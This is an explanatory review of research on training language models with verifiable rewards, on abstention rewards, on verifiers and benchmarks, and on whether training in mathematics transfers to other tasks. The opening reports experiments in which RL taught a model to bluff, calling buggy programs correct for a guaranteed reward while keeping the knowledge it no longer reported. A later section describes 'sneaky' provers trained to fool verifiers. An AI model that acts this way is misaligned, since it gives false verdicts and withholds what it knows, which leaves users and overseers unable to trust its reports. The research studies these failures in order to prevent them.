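The school mathematics runs are one case of a wider result, which covers any task where one reply earns a guaranteed reward and another earns a reward only if it passes a check. In the abstention runs, the reply with the guaranteed reward was "I don't know", but on other tasks it can be a false claim.

Suppose a model has to judge whether a program is correct. It can say "buggy" and give an input on which the program fails, which a checker can confirm. It can also say "correct", which tests can't prove. If "correct" always earns a reward of $b$, the model can bluff by saying it about a buggy program and still receive $b$. Trying to find the bug earns $r$ with probability $p$, the model's success rate, so the expected reward is $pr$. Training should therefore favour bluffing when $pr$ is less than $b$, and honest attempts when $pr$ is greater than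 $b$.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on a 3-billion-parameter coding model that found a valid failing input in 73.5% of its attempts. Before training, it correctly identified 66% of buggy programs and 80% of correct ones.

| $pr/b$ | Buggy programs called buggy, at the end | Correct programs called correct, at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% |

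The run at 1.25 first fell to 0% and was still recovering when training ended. The reason is that the training set also contained correct programs, on which "correct" is the right verdict. Learning to say it there made the model say it about buggy programs too. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore use a stricter condition for honesty to rise at a given step:

$$\frac{\tilde{p}\,r}{b} > 1 + \kappa$$

Here $\tilde{p}$ is the current success rate, weighted towards programs on which the model still gives both verdicts, and $\kappa$ is the pull from the correct programs, which fades as the model's verdicts on them become consistent. When the reward for finding bugs is too high, the spillover runs the other way, which is why the model in the last row called most correct programs buggy.

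The success rate $\tilde{p}$ also changes during training. With a real checker, only valid attempts earn reward, so the model gets better at making them. A model that starts slightly below the threshold can still recover if it improves fast enough, before its honest attempts die out. This is the race in the paper's title. On a logic task with $pr/b$ at 0.95, all four runs recovered, and the models ended up giving the honest verdict in 68 to 85% of the cases where bluffing was possible. In four matching runs, honest attempts were rewarded at random, with probability equal to the model's starting success rate. Improving did not increase those models' reward, and all four ended up giving the honest verdict in 1% or less of such cases.

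This suggests a schedule that starts with a generous reward for honest attempts and lowers it only once the model's success rate has risen above the threshold for the lower reward. On a harder version of the logic task, three models trained this way ended 78 to 82% honest. Three trained at the lower reward from the start fell to between 4 and 15% and ended at 20 to 47%. The equivalent for abstention would start with a small penalty for errors and raise it as accuracy improves, but Bottman and Oblomkov didn't try the schedule on mathematics.

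No run that began with $pr/b$ above 1 collapsed in any of the seven combinations of model and task, though the models were small and many results rest on one run. After models collapsed on the simpler logic task, a simple classifier fitted to their internal signals before training could still separate the two kinds of case, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. The models had kept the information needed for the honest verdict but stopped reporting it, so "bluffing" seems a fair word.

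### Other rewards for abstaining

Other researchers have tried different rewards for the same three outcomes. Each set of rewards implies a confidence above which answering pays:

$$c > \frac{R_{\text{abstain}} - R_{\text{wrong}}}{R_{\text{right}} - R_{\text{wrong}}}$$

The table applies this formula to three published rewards, each of which gives 1 point for a right answer. The tests differ, so only the changes within a row are comparable.

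| Reward and model | Wrong | Abstain | Answering pays above | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jha and colleagues, Qwen-3-4B | −1 | 0.3 | 65% | 67.5% → 48.0% | 32.5% → 10.3% |
| Jha and colleagues, Granite 2B | −1 | 0.3 | 65% | 46.8% → 0% | 53.2% → 0% |
| TruthRL, Llama 3 8B | −1 | 0 | 50% | 32.9% → 42.2% | 30.7% → 20.3% |
| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 0 | 0.1 | 10% | 33.7% → 41.2% | 65.9% → 18.8% |

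Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, used multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Their Qwen model's right answers fell by 19.5 points and its wrong answers by 22.2 points. That is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least 0.88 times as much harm as a right answer does good, which is surely true in medicine. Granite, a smaller IBM model, abstained on every question. Bottman and Oblomkov's comparison would have predicted both outcomes, since Qwen's starting accuracy was just above 65% and Granite's was far below it. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

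On competition mathematics, Granite almost never said "I don't know", so reinforcement learning had no such answers to reinforce. Jha and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned it on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, it got 35% right and 26% wrong, compared with about 50% each at the start. Reinforcement learning without the extra step had produced 66% right and 34% wrong, so teaching abstention this way reduced right answers by 31 points and wrong answers by 8. Jha and colleagues compare the result with the starting model instead, and present it as halving the errors for a modest loss of accuracy.

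In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave only a small reward for refusing to answer. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, their Qwen model made far fewer errors and got more answers right. However, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics test, fell from 62.5% to 55.0%. MiMo, a model from Xiaomi, rose from 49.2% to 66.6% on the same test after the same training. The researchers suspect that their mathematics data was worse than the data Qwen had originally learned from. Both models also wrote shorter answers to open-ended questions, with fewer factual claims, which made the answers more accurate but less informative.

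#### Rewards that take confidence into account

TruthRL treats all wrong answers alike and all abstentions alike. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) changes both for models that answer from retrieved Wikipedia passages. It estimates confidence from the probabilities the model gave to its own words, then subtracts half the Brier penalty from the reward. A wrong answer with 90% confidence earns about −1.41, and one with 30% confidence earns about −1.05.

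The reward for abstaining depends on the model's other attempts at the same question. If one attempt is right and five are wrong, there is a 94% chance that the model's underlying accuracy on that question is below one half, assuming all accuracies were equally likely beforehand. The reward for abstaining is then +0.44. If five are right and one is wrong, the reward is −0.44. This penalizes the model for abstaining on questions it can usually answer.

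CalibraRL reduced the average expected calibration error (ECE) by 30.8%, from about 0.35 to 0.24, which is still a large gap between confidence and accuracy. Its improvement over TruthRL depended on the model. With Qwen, it raised the average share of right answers over three tests from 38.3% to 40.0% and reduced wrong answers from 22.9% to 19.2%. With Llama, it reduced wrong answers from 20.3% to 14.2%, but right answers fell by about as much, from 42.2% to 36.0%. When Llama was rewarded only for right answers, it got 53.8% right and 46.1% wrong, and almost never abstained.

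#### Questions that nobody can answer

Some questions cannot be answered because they omit necessary information. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) give the example of a problem that asks for $x^2 + y$ but never defines $y$. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to abstain on such questions and say what was missing. Abstaining earned 0.3 points, and a correct explanation earned another 0.7.

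The model's refusal rate on unanswerable questions rose from 9.4% to 68.1%. Its accuracy on answerable questions also rose, from 48.8% to 57.2%, and its rate of mistakenly claiming ignorance rose slightly, from 18.8% to 20.4%. But a version trained without any unanswerable questions reached 67.5% accuracy on answerable ones, so learning to refuse seems to have left accuracy about 10 points lower than it would otherwise have been.

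Abstain-R1 lost a point for answering "I don't know" to an answerable question, but lost nothing for a wrong answer. When Liang, Zhai and Kang removed this penalty, mistaken claims of ignorance rose to 36.2%. The penalty prevents excessive caution, but if a question has an answer the model can't find, guessing then always scores higher than admitting ignorance. The model therefore learned to recognize defective questions rather than the limits of its own knowledge.

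## Using mathematics to test ways of making models reliable

Researchers who want a model to check its work, or to admit that it doesn't know, often try their method on mathematics first, even if they care more about medicine or law. In 2024 some of them hoped that mathematics would be a way to build more reliable chatbots as well as a convenient test. The Star's *Is math the path to chatbots that don’t make stuff up?*, a New York Times story from September of that year, describes the start-up Harmonic as part of an effort to build AI that never hallucinates.

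Tudor Achim, Harmonic's chief executive, gave the company's system Aristotle a puzzle about a 10-by-10 table of numbers. If you list the smallest number in each row and the largest in each column, can the largest number on the first list ever be greater than the smallest on the second? Aristotle answered no and wrote a program that verified the answer. The answer is correct because every row shares a cell with every column, and the number there is at least the row's minimum and at most the column's maximum. Achim said that any answer the system could output was "basically guaranteed to be correct". David Silver of Google DeepMind called this approach "a path around hallucinations".

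The claim has held up fairly well in mathematics, apart from mistranslated statements and occasional bugs in proof checkers. But Aristotle gives no answer when it finds no proof, so the guarantee doesn't cover how many questions it can answer. That number has grown. In *Calabi-Yau at 50*, Yang-Hui He (2026) credits Aristotle and DeepMind's Aletheia with resolving 13 of some 700 Erdős problems by September 2026.

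The hope for chatbots has not come true in the same way, and none comes with a guarantee like Aristotle's for ordinary questions. Angela Fan, a researcher at Meta, objected in the 2024 story that outside mathematics there is often no absolute right or wrong for a system to learn from. Silver replied that the physical world has verifiable truths too, such as sound travelling at 343 metres per second. That figure is for air at about 20 °C, so a checker would have to know the conditions, which people seldom state in conversation.

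### Why researchers start with mathematics

Mathematics meets nearly all of Wei's criteria for an easily checked task. The answers are exact, so a researcher can tell whether a method reduced errors without asking a panel of readers. Yang-Hui He borrows the term "Platonic data" for mathematical data, which contains no noise or measurement error. Attempts also cost little because they don't require patients or a laboratory. There are huge numbers of problems at every level from primary school to research, so researchers can choose a set that their model solves about half the time.

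Yang-Hui He adds a commercial reason. AI companies want to sell verifiability, and mathematics is the cleanest test of whether a machine is correct.

Mathematics is also unforgiving. If a solution has 20 steps and the model gets each one right 98% of the time, the chance that the whole solution is right is:

$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

If a model gets each step of a solution right 98% of the time, and errors are independent, it has a 13% chance of completing a 100-step solution without a mistake. Raising the accuracy of each step to 99.9% raises that chance to 90%. A small gain in reliability per step therefore produces a large, easily measured change in the score. In a condolence letter, one clumsy sentence does little harm, so a method that removed it might have no visible effect on readers' ratings.

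The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one. This was roughly true of models in 2021, which had no mechanism for doing so. Reasoning models such as R1 often go back and correct a step, so they do better than the calculation predicts.

### Picking the best of many solutions

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school mathematics problems that many later studies used. People wrote the problems, each of which takes two to eight steps of simple arithmetic. The researchers, at OpenAI, first fine-tuned GPT-3 models on worked solutions. Accuracy improved so slowly with model size that they estimated, by naive extrapolation, that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of the test problems, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3 had.

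A second model was then trained as a verifier. The first model wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and software marked each one right or wrong by its final answer. From these examples, the verifier learned to estimate the probability that a solution was right. On each test problem, the first model again wrote 100 solutions, and the system returned the one with the highest estimate. With the full training set, adding the verifier helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. With small training sets it didn't help, probably because the verifier memorized the answers instead of learning to recognize sound reasoning.

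With a 6-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose until the verifier had about 400 solutions to choose from, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a longer search is more likely to turn up a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect, known as over-optimization, a year later.

GSM8K is now easy. The small Qwen model in Bottman and Oblomkov's abstention experiments initially solved 70% of the training problems, with millions of times fewer parameters than the 2021 estimate. However, it had probably been trained on many similar problems. The method is still used, for example in NVIDIA's 2026 Olympiad entry, and RLVR now uses the same final-answer marks to train the model that writes the solutions.

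#### What repeated tries add

Suppose a verifier never makes a mistake and a model solves a problem 10% of the time. Its pass@20, the chance that at least one of 20 tries succeeds, is:

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$$

If a model answers a problem correctly 10% of the time and a verifier can recognize a correct answer, together they succeed 88% of the time with 20 independent tries and 99% with 44. The model itself has not improved, because a single answer, or one picked at random from the 20, is still right only 10% of the time. A user who asks once and has no verifier therefore gets none of the gain. RLVR, when it works, raises the 10% itself. A published score can reflect either kind of gain, so it means little unless the developer also states how many attempts the model made and how the final answer was chosen.

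Real problems also vary in difficulty, which makes repeated tries less useful than the formula suggests. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested a DeepSeek model on SWE-bench Lite, a set of reported bugs in real software. The model repaired 15.9% of the bugs with one try each and 56% with 250 tries each. If it had a 15.9% chance of repairing each bug on every try, 250 tries would have repaired practically all of them. So it must have had almost no chance on many of the bugs.

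Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a case with a nearly perfect verifier. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, had a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempt 68 unsolved Erdős problems, with Lean checking the proofs. With one attempt per problem and a limit of $300 on each, it solved two. Further attempts with larger budgets raised the total to five, at a cost of over $220,000. The extra attempts only partly explain the increase. Every solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300, so no number of attempts at the original limit would have produced those solutions. On most of the other problems, the model failed two to five times.

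### Grading every step

To train their verifier, Cobbe and colleagues labelled solutions only by whether the final answer was right, so a solution with two mistakes that cancelled out counted as a good example. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared this training with a more expensive kind in which people judge each step.

The researchers had a version of GPT-4 solve competition problems from the MATH dataset. People then marked each step of the solutions as right, wrong or neutral, stopping at the first wrong one. This produced 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. To avoid spending effort on obvious mistakes, the researchers mostly chose solutions that had the wrong answer but that their current grader rated highly. In a smaller experiment, choosing solutions this way made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

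The step grader estimates the probability that each step is right and multiplies the estimates to score the solution. A solution with nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.2 scores 0.18, which suits mathematics because one bad step ruins the result. Choosing from up to 1,860 solutions per problem, it picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems. These problems later became the standard test MATH-500. A grader trained only on final answers did slightly better than taking the most common answer, but clearly worse than the step grader.

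Lightman and colleagues also used questions from recent exams, which were too new to be in the model's training text. For each question, the graders chose from 100 solutions.

| Exam | Step grader | Final-answer grader | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 (mathematics contests) | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
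| All 234 questions | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

On all three AP exams, the final-answer grader was worse than a simple vote. The two graders had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models and identical solutions, using the large step grader instead of people to label the solutions. Grading steps still worked better. An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues had found little difference on school problems, so the advantage may depend on harder problems or more labels. As in the 2021 experiment, Lightman and colleagues used the graders only to select solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

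Human labels were too expensive to collect for every new kind of problem. *Math-Shepherd*, from later in 2023, labels a step by having a model finish the solution from there several times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. *LeanPRM* (2026) instead gets its labels from Lean and uses them to train a grader that takes only ordinary language as input.

Cheaper labels don't solve every problem with step graders. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that step graders typically fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that a step grader is still a learned judge, which a model can learn to exploit. DeepSeek instead trained R1 in mathematics by grading its final answers. Newer graders, such as DeepSeekMath-V2's, still try to locate mistakes.

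### Solutions that a weaker model can check

Training for correct answers can also make solutions harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained a GPT-4-family model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its accuracy improved, but it began to solve each problem in several ways at once, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

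The researchers therefore trained the model, called the *prover*, against a much smaller verifier. The prover earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier when its role was "helpful", and for wrong but convincing solutions when its role was "sneaky". After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from both roles, so it had to learn to spot the latest convincing errors.

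Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. The contractors also got better at judging the helpful solutions, although the training used no human ratings of readability. By the end, the helpful solutions were as easy to judge as those from before training, and more of them were right. But the model was less accurate than the one trained on correctness alone, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*.

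The method worked with a smaller verifier, pretrained with about a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's computing. With a ten-thousandth, training was unstable, and a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues can't rule out that better settings would have fixed this. They also say their test of whether sneaky solutions fool people may be flawed. The training also needs an answer key to determine each solution's reward.

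DeepSeek's reward for keeping R1's reasoning in one language also lowered the model's performance. As one remedy, Kirchner and colleagues suggest letting a model reason in whatever way works best, then having it write a separate solution for the reader. Reasoning models already separate their working from their final answer, but the answer is not always easy to follow.

### Choosing the test problems

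A method that seems to work on familiar problems may only have helped a model recall them. The safest test problems are therefore new and unpublished, since even random rewards can look useful when a model has already seen the test problems in training. The problems also have to be hard enough that some models fail, but not so hard that all do, or they can't be used to compare models.

Very few people can check the answer key for hard problems, and a model can lose a point for a correct answer if a problem is faulty. In May 2026, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of hard mathematics problems. The corrected version, released in June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

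Researchers should also grade more than the final answer. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) argues that even very hard final-answer tests don't clearly measure reasoning, because memorized patterns and shortcuts can lead to right answers. FrontierMath makes blind guessing useless by asking for exact answers, often whole numbers with dozens of digits, but a right answer still doesn't show whether the reasoning behind it was sound.

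### How FrontierMath Tier 4 filled up

When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in late 2024, models solved less than 2% of its problems. In 2025 it added Tier 4, 50 problems that professors and postdocs wrote as short research projects. Epoch AI thought some might remain unsolved by AI "for decades", according to a passage quoted in *AI co-mathematician* (2026). The best scores rose as follows.

| Date | System | Score on Tier 4 |
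|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 6.3% |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% |
| May 2026 | AI co-mathematician | 48% |
| Summer 2026 | Claude Fable | about 90% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% |

The figure for July 2025 comes from Wolf (2025), *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*. Other accounts put the best score at the tier's launch at about 5%. On 12 September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier *saturated*, meaning it can no longer separate the best models.

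The rise was real but less smooth than it looks in the table. The AI co-mathematician, a system of cooperating AI agents, had no limit on how much text it could generate, unlike models in Epoch AI's usual tests. More importantly, the scores up to May come from the uncorrected problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the June update corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed seven. If most of those errors affected the answer, even a perfect model could not have scored much above 60% before the update. Some of the jump from 48% to 90% therefore came from correcting the test.

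OpenAI also paid for the benchmark and has access to many of its problems and solutions, which is a reasonable cause for suspicion. But Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of the eight problems GPT-5 Pro solved over two runs were among the 20 that OpenAI had not seen. Access therefore doesn't seem to explain the company's success, at least at that stage.

Two problems in the corrected tier are public, so the score counts only the other 41, and 97.6% means 40 of them were solved. Suppose one model has a true success rate of 96% and another has 99%. On average, the first would miss 1.6 problems and the second 0.4, so the weaker model could easily score higher by chance. If a new training method made one of them more reliable, this test would hardly show it.

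Yang-Hui He, who helped write Tier 4, overstates the results when he concludes that AI can solve a typical well-defined research problem 90% of the time. The tier contains only problems whose answers their authors already knew and could put in a form that a program can compare. In the same month, GPT-6 Astra scored 3% on the 68 unsolved Erdős problems, where it also had to write a proof in Lean.

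### Newer tests designed with mathematicians

AI companies regularly announce solutions to famous problems, but these announcements can't replace a test. *FrontierMath Erdős* calls them "a numerator without a denominator", because the companies seldom say how many problems their models tried and failed to solve. A benchmark of unsolved problems fixes the list of problems in advance, so failures can be counted, and a model can't have memorized published solutions because there are none.

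The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, chose the 68 for their difficulty and interest. Requiring a Lean proof makes the grading dependable but adds work that has little to do with finding the idea. OpenAI's 18-page disproof of another Erdős conjecture took 1.2 million lines to formalize, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep result that the paper could cite. A model might therefore find a correct argument and still fail the test.

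FrontierMath: Open Problems instead uses unsolved problems. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, working mathematicians propose them, an editorial board assesses how notable they are, and a program must be able to check any solution. By autumn 2026, Yang-Hui He counted ten of 49 as solved, five by AI alone and five by people working with AI. Epoch AI estimates that 10 to 40% of the problems have no solution of the required kind, so the highest possible score is unknown.

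First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, grades how well a solution is written, which neither of the other tests does. It uses problems that its contributors have solved in their own research but not published, and experts read the AI's proofs. In June, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported that the best model got six or seven of the ten problems in the second batch right. For the third batch, whose results First Proof (2026) published in October, thirty experts graded anonymous solutions for correctness, exposition and credit to earlier work, and wrong answers now scored worse than no answer.

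GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems for $36. ProofCouncil, software that calls Astra many times and checks its work, solved nine for $1,888, about 52 times as much. This is another case where the system around a model improved on the model's single answer. Only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations. A third of ProofCouncil's responses received negative average scores for exposition, so correct proofs can still be hard to read. A system built on Kimi K3, an openly available model, made major errors in everything it submitted, despite the new penalty.

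In 2026, Harmonic announced a benchmark with the American Institute of Mathematics that contains more than 50 number theory problems (Axios, *Harmonic launches new AI math benchmark*). Working mathematicians choose the problems, and the scores will cover whether a model's answers are right and whether it helps the mathematicians make progress.

### Ability is not the same as reliability

A nearly perfect score on FrontierMath is mainly evidence of ability. Like most benchmarks, FrontierMath penalizes a wrong answer no more than a missing one. The score also doesn't show whether GPT-6 Astra was uncertain about the one problem it missed, which is what a user would most want to know.

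A single score also leaves out consistency. GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems in each of two runs. It solved eight different problems in total, but only four of them both times. The setups differed slightly, which may explain part of the difference. Researchers would learn more about reliability by repeating each problem several times and recording wrong answers separately from abstentions than from another point of accuracy.

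Mathematics problems are also unusually well specified. A good problem contains all the information needed to solve it, its terms have fixed meanings, and the answer doesn't depend on who is asking. A patient describing a pain, by contrast, may leave out the most important detail, and the doctor has to notice that it is missing. A model can solve research problems in mathematics without ever having to notice missing information.

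A failure in mathematics is often more informative than a success. If a verifier can be fooled on school arithmetic, where every problem has a known answer, there is little reason to trust a similar verifier with legal advice. A method that succeeds in mathematics may do so because answers there can be checked reliably. For example, picking the best of 20 solutions works well when a verifier can reliably recognize the right one, but nobody has such a verifier for most requests for advice.

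## Finding out whether gains in mathematics carry over to other work

To learn whether training in mathematics makes a model a better adviser, researchers have to test its advice as well as its mathematics, before and after the training. Comparing two finished products won't answer the question, because they differ in size, training text and much else.

### What a fair comparison needs

RLVR and RLHF normally differ in both their training prompts and the source of their reward, so a fair comparison changes only one at a time. Suppose a model trained on mathematics with a verifier scores 30 in conversation, and one trained on chat prompts with a reward model scores 61. Either the prompts or the reward could explain the gap. If a model trained on mathematics with the reward model scores 34, changing the reward added 4 points and changing the prompts added 27. Nobody can run the remaining combination,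 chat prompts with a verifier, because most chat prompts have no right answer to check against.

Conversation, factual accuracy and abstention each need their own test, since a model can improve at one and get worse at another. A test of abstention has to include answerable questions, or a model that declines everything will get full marks. Researchers should repeat at least one training run, because the same training with different random choices gives slightly different scores.

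### One algorithm, several prompts and rewards

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Riverside, made this comparison in *Where and What to Reward?* Every main run started from Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters, and used PPO with 5,000 prompts and 60 rounds of training. The prompts were competition mathematics, web questions from many subjects with known answers, or chat requests, such as one for affordable accommodation in Hong Kong. The reward model scored whole replies and had no access to a reference answer.

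| Prompts | Source of the reward | MATH-500 | AIME 2024–2026 | HumanEval (code) | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Web questions | Verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Web questions | Reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
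| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

The last column shows how often an AI judge preferred the model's reply to GPT-4 Turbo's, adjusted for reply length.

On MATH-500, the chat-trained model solved only three fewer problems than the model trained on mathematics with a verifier, although 4.4% of its training prompts concerned mathematics or statistics. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of the problems to about 20%, and formatting had caused few errors to begin with, so the gains didn't come only from learning to put answers in a box.

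Chat scores depended on both the prompts and the reward. Switching from a verifier to the reward model raised them by 4.4 points with mathematics prompts and by 12.7 with web questions, probably because correct replies to a competition problem differ little in quality. Training on more checkable questions didn't make up for the difference. General-Reasoner, an earlier 4-billion-parameter model, was trained with a verifier on 230,000 web questions, 46 times as many prompts as in these runs. It had the highest AIME score, 16.1, but scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval.

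Even the rise from 4.3 to 29.9 may overstate how much the model learned about conversation from mathematics. Before training, a quarter of its replies on Arena-Hard, another test with open-ended requests, hit the length limit. After training on mathematics, only 3% did. A Llama model that could already hold a conversation gained much less from training on mathematics with a verifier, and its AlpacaEval score rose only from 20.8 to 23.3. Training on chat prompts with the reward model raised its score to 35.1.

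### How a preference score could teach mathematics

At this scale, models trained with a preference score did almost as well at mathematics as models trained with a verifier, and much better at conversation. Preference training therefore improved correctness as well as pleasantness.

Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may already encode some aspects of correctness and good reasoning. This is plausible, because people who compare two solutions often prefer the correct one. The reward model wouldn't need to be very accurate, because training can tolerate many random errors in the reward. But the explanation is untested. It could be checked directly by giving the reward model right and wrong solutions written in the same style and counting how often it scores the right one higher.

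The Qwen model may also have needed very little training. After four of the 60 rounds, the mathematics run with a verifier had made about half of its eventual gain on MATH-500, and the chat run had made about three quarters. The Llama model gained at most 4.2 points from any of the rewards. A run with random rewards would have helped separate these explanations. But fine-tuning the same base model on example conversations lowered its MATH-500 score to 46.2, so not all training helps.

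The runs were also short. A reward model that works well for 60 rounds might do worse over thousands, which is why DeepSeek used its own reward model only at the end of R1's training.

### Training on both

Developers who want both abilities can mix the two kinds of prompt or train on one kind and then the other. The table gives results for the same 4-billion-parameter model.

| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
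|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only, reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model for both | 78.6 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Half mathematics with a verifier, half chat with the reward model | 81.0 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Mathematics with a verifier, then chat with the reward model | 83.2 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Chat with the reward model, then mathematics with a verifier | 80.4 | 52.2 | 80.2 |
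| Chat with the reward model, then web questions with a verifier | 79.6 | 60.4 | 78.7 |

Starting with mathematics gave the best mathematics score, but the two-stage runs also had twice as many prompts and twice the training. Without a run on 10,000 chat prompts, it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the order.

The two conversation tests also give conflicting results. Training on mathematics and then on chat scored much worse than training on chat alone on AlpacaEval, but slightly better on Arena-Hard. When Yin and colleagues repeated the mixture that used the reward model for both halves, it scored 80.6 on MATH-500 in one run and 78.6 in the other. The mixture with a verifier scored 81.0, so its advantage in mathematics may be due to chance.

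### How far the result extends

The pattern also appeared in a model with 8 billion parameters. Training on mathematics with a verifier raised its score from 68.4 to 82.4 on MATH-500 and from 14.2 to 35.6 on AlpacaEval, while training on chat prompts with the reward model raised the same starting scores to 81.0 and 63.6. On AIME, the verifier run lost its earlier small advantage, scoring 13.5 against 15.7 for the chat run.

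A second judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gave much lower scores: 21.9 on AlpacaEval for the 4-billion-parameter chat model and 8.9 for the mathematics model. The gap shrank from 31 points to 13, but the chat model still scored higher. Since a reward model and an AI judge may both give high scores to answers that people wouldn't like, human readers would be a better test.

The models answered single requests without extended reasoning, in at most 3,072 tokens during training. Yin and colleagues measured ability in mathematics, code and conversation, but not hallucination or abstention. A model could improve in all three areas while becoming more likely to hallucinate.

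### Learning mathematics by practice or by imitation

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open reasoning models and found that most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved at other tasks. Models trained by reinforcement learning generally transferred their gains to other tasks better than models fine-tuned on worked solutions. To rule out other differences between the models, the researchers then trained Qwen3-14B-Base both ways on the same mathematics problems.

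| | Before | Reinforcement learning | Imitating a reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Science, code, planning and medicine, average | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| HaluEval (recognizing made-up content) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

(The paper prints 60.0 instead of 51.0 in the second row, but its four scores average 51.0.)

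Imitation improved the model's mathematics nearly as much as reinforcement learning did, but it damaged other abilities and changed how the model wrote. In a resignation email to a boss, the model trained by imitation made 158 word choices that the base model would have ranked differently, including "Wait" and "Hmm", while the model trained by reinforcement learning made 14.

Some of these scores probably measure answer format more than ability. HaluEval questions normally need only a yes or no, so random guessing would score about 50. A model that scores 2.3 has almost certainly stopped giving answers in a form the software recognizes. That is a fault, but it doesn't show that the model can no longer recognize false statements.

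The paper's summary measure, the *transferability index*, can also be misleading. It divides the average relative gain on other tasks by the average relative gain in mathematics. A version trained to imitate shorter solutions improved in mathematics only from 27.7 to 32.3, yet its index for other reasoning tasks was 741.5, compared with 79.6 for reinforcement learning. The index was so high because the small gain in mathematics made the divisor small and the score on one planning test rose from 10.7 to 69.3.

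### A less encouraging result

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared each of 18 open models with the model it was trained from. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 points on the kinds of task used in training and fell by 3.2 points on other kinds. Twelve of the 18 models got worse on those other kinds.

The researchers also ran controlled experiments with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, training it on 40,000 problems from one area at a time. Training on mathematics raised scores in mathematics and code but lowered them on a group of tests covering law, finance and medicine. Training on questions from other subjects raised mathematics scores but not scores on that group. As in the Riverside experiment, training in other areas helped mathematics more than training in mathematics helped other areas.

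However, when Hu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics, its accuracy outside mathematics rose by 1.4 points. They emphasize that gains inside and outside mathematics differed by about 5 points for both models. That is true, but a small gain is very different from a loss for a user. Format is a problem here as well. One Llama model in the survey scored 3.3% on PubMedQA before its extra training, although guessing would get about a third of these medical questions right, since the possible answers are yes, no and maybe.

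### When a model should decline

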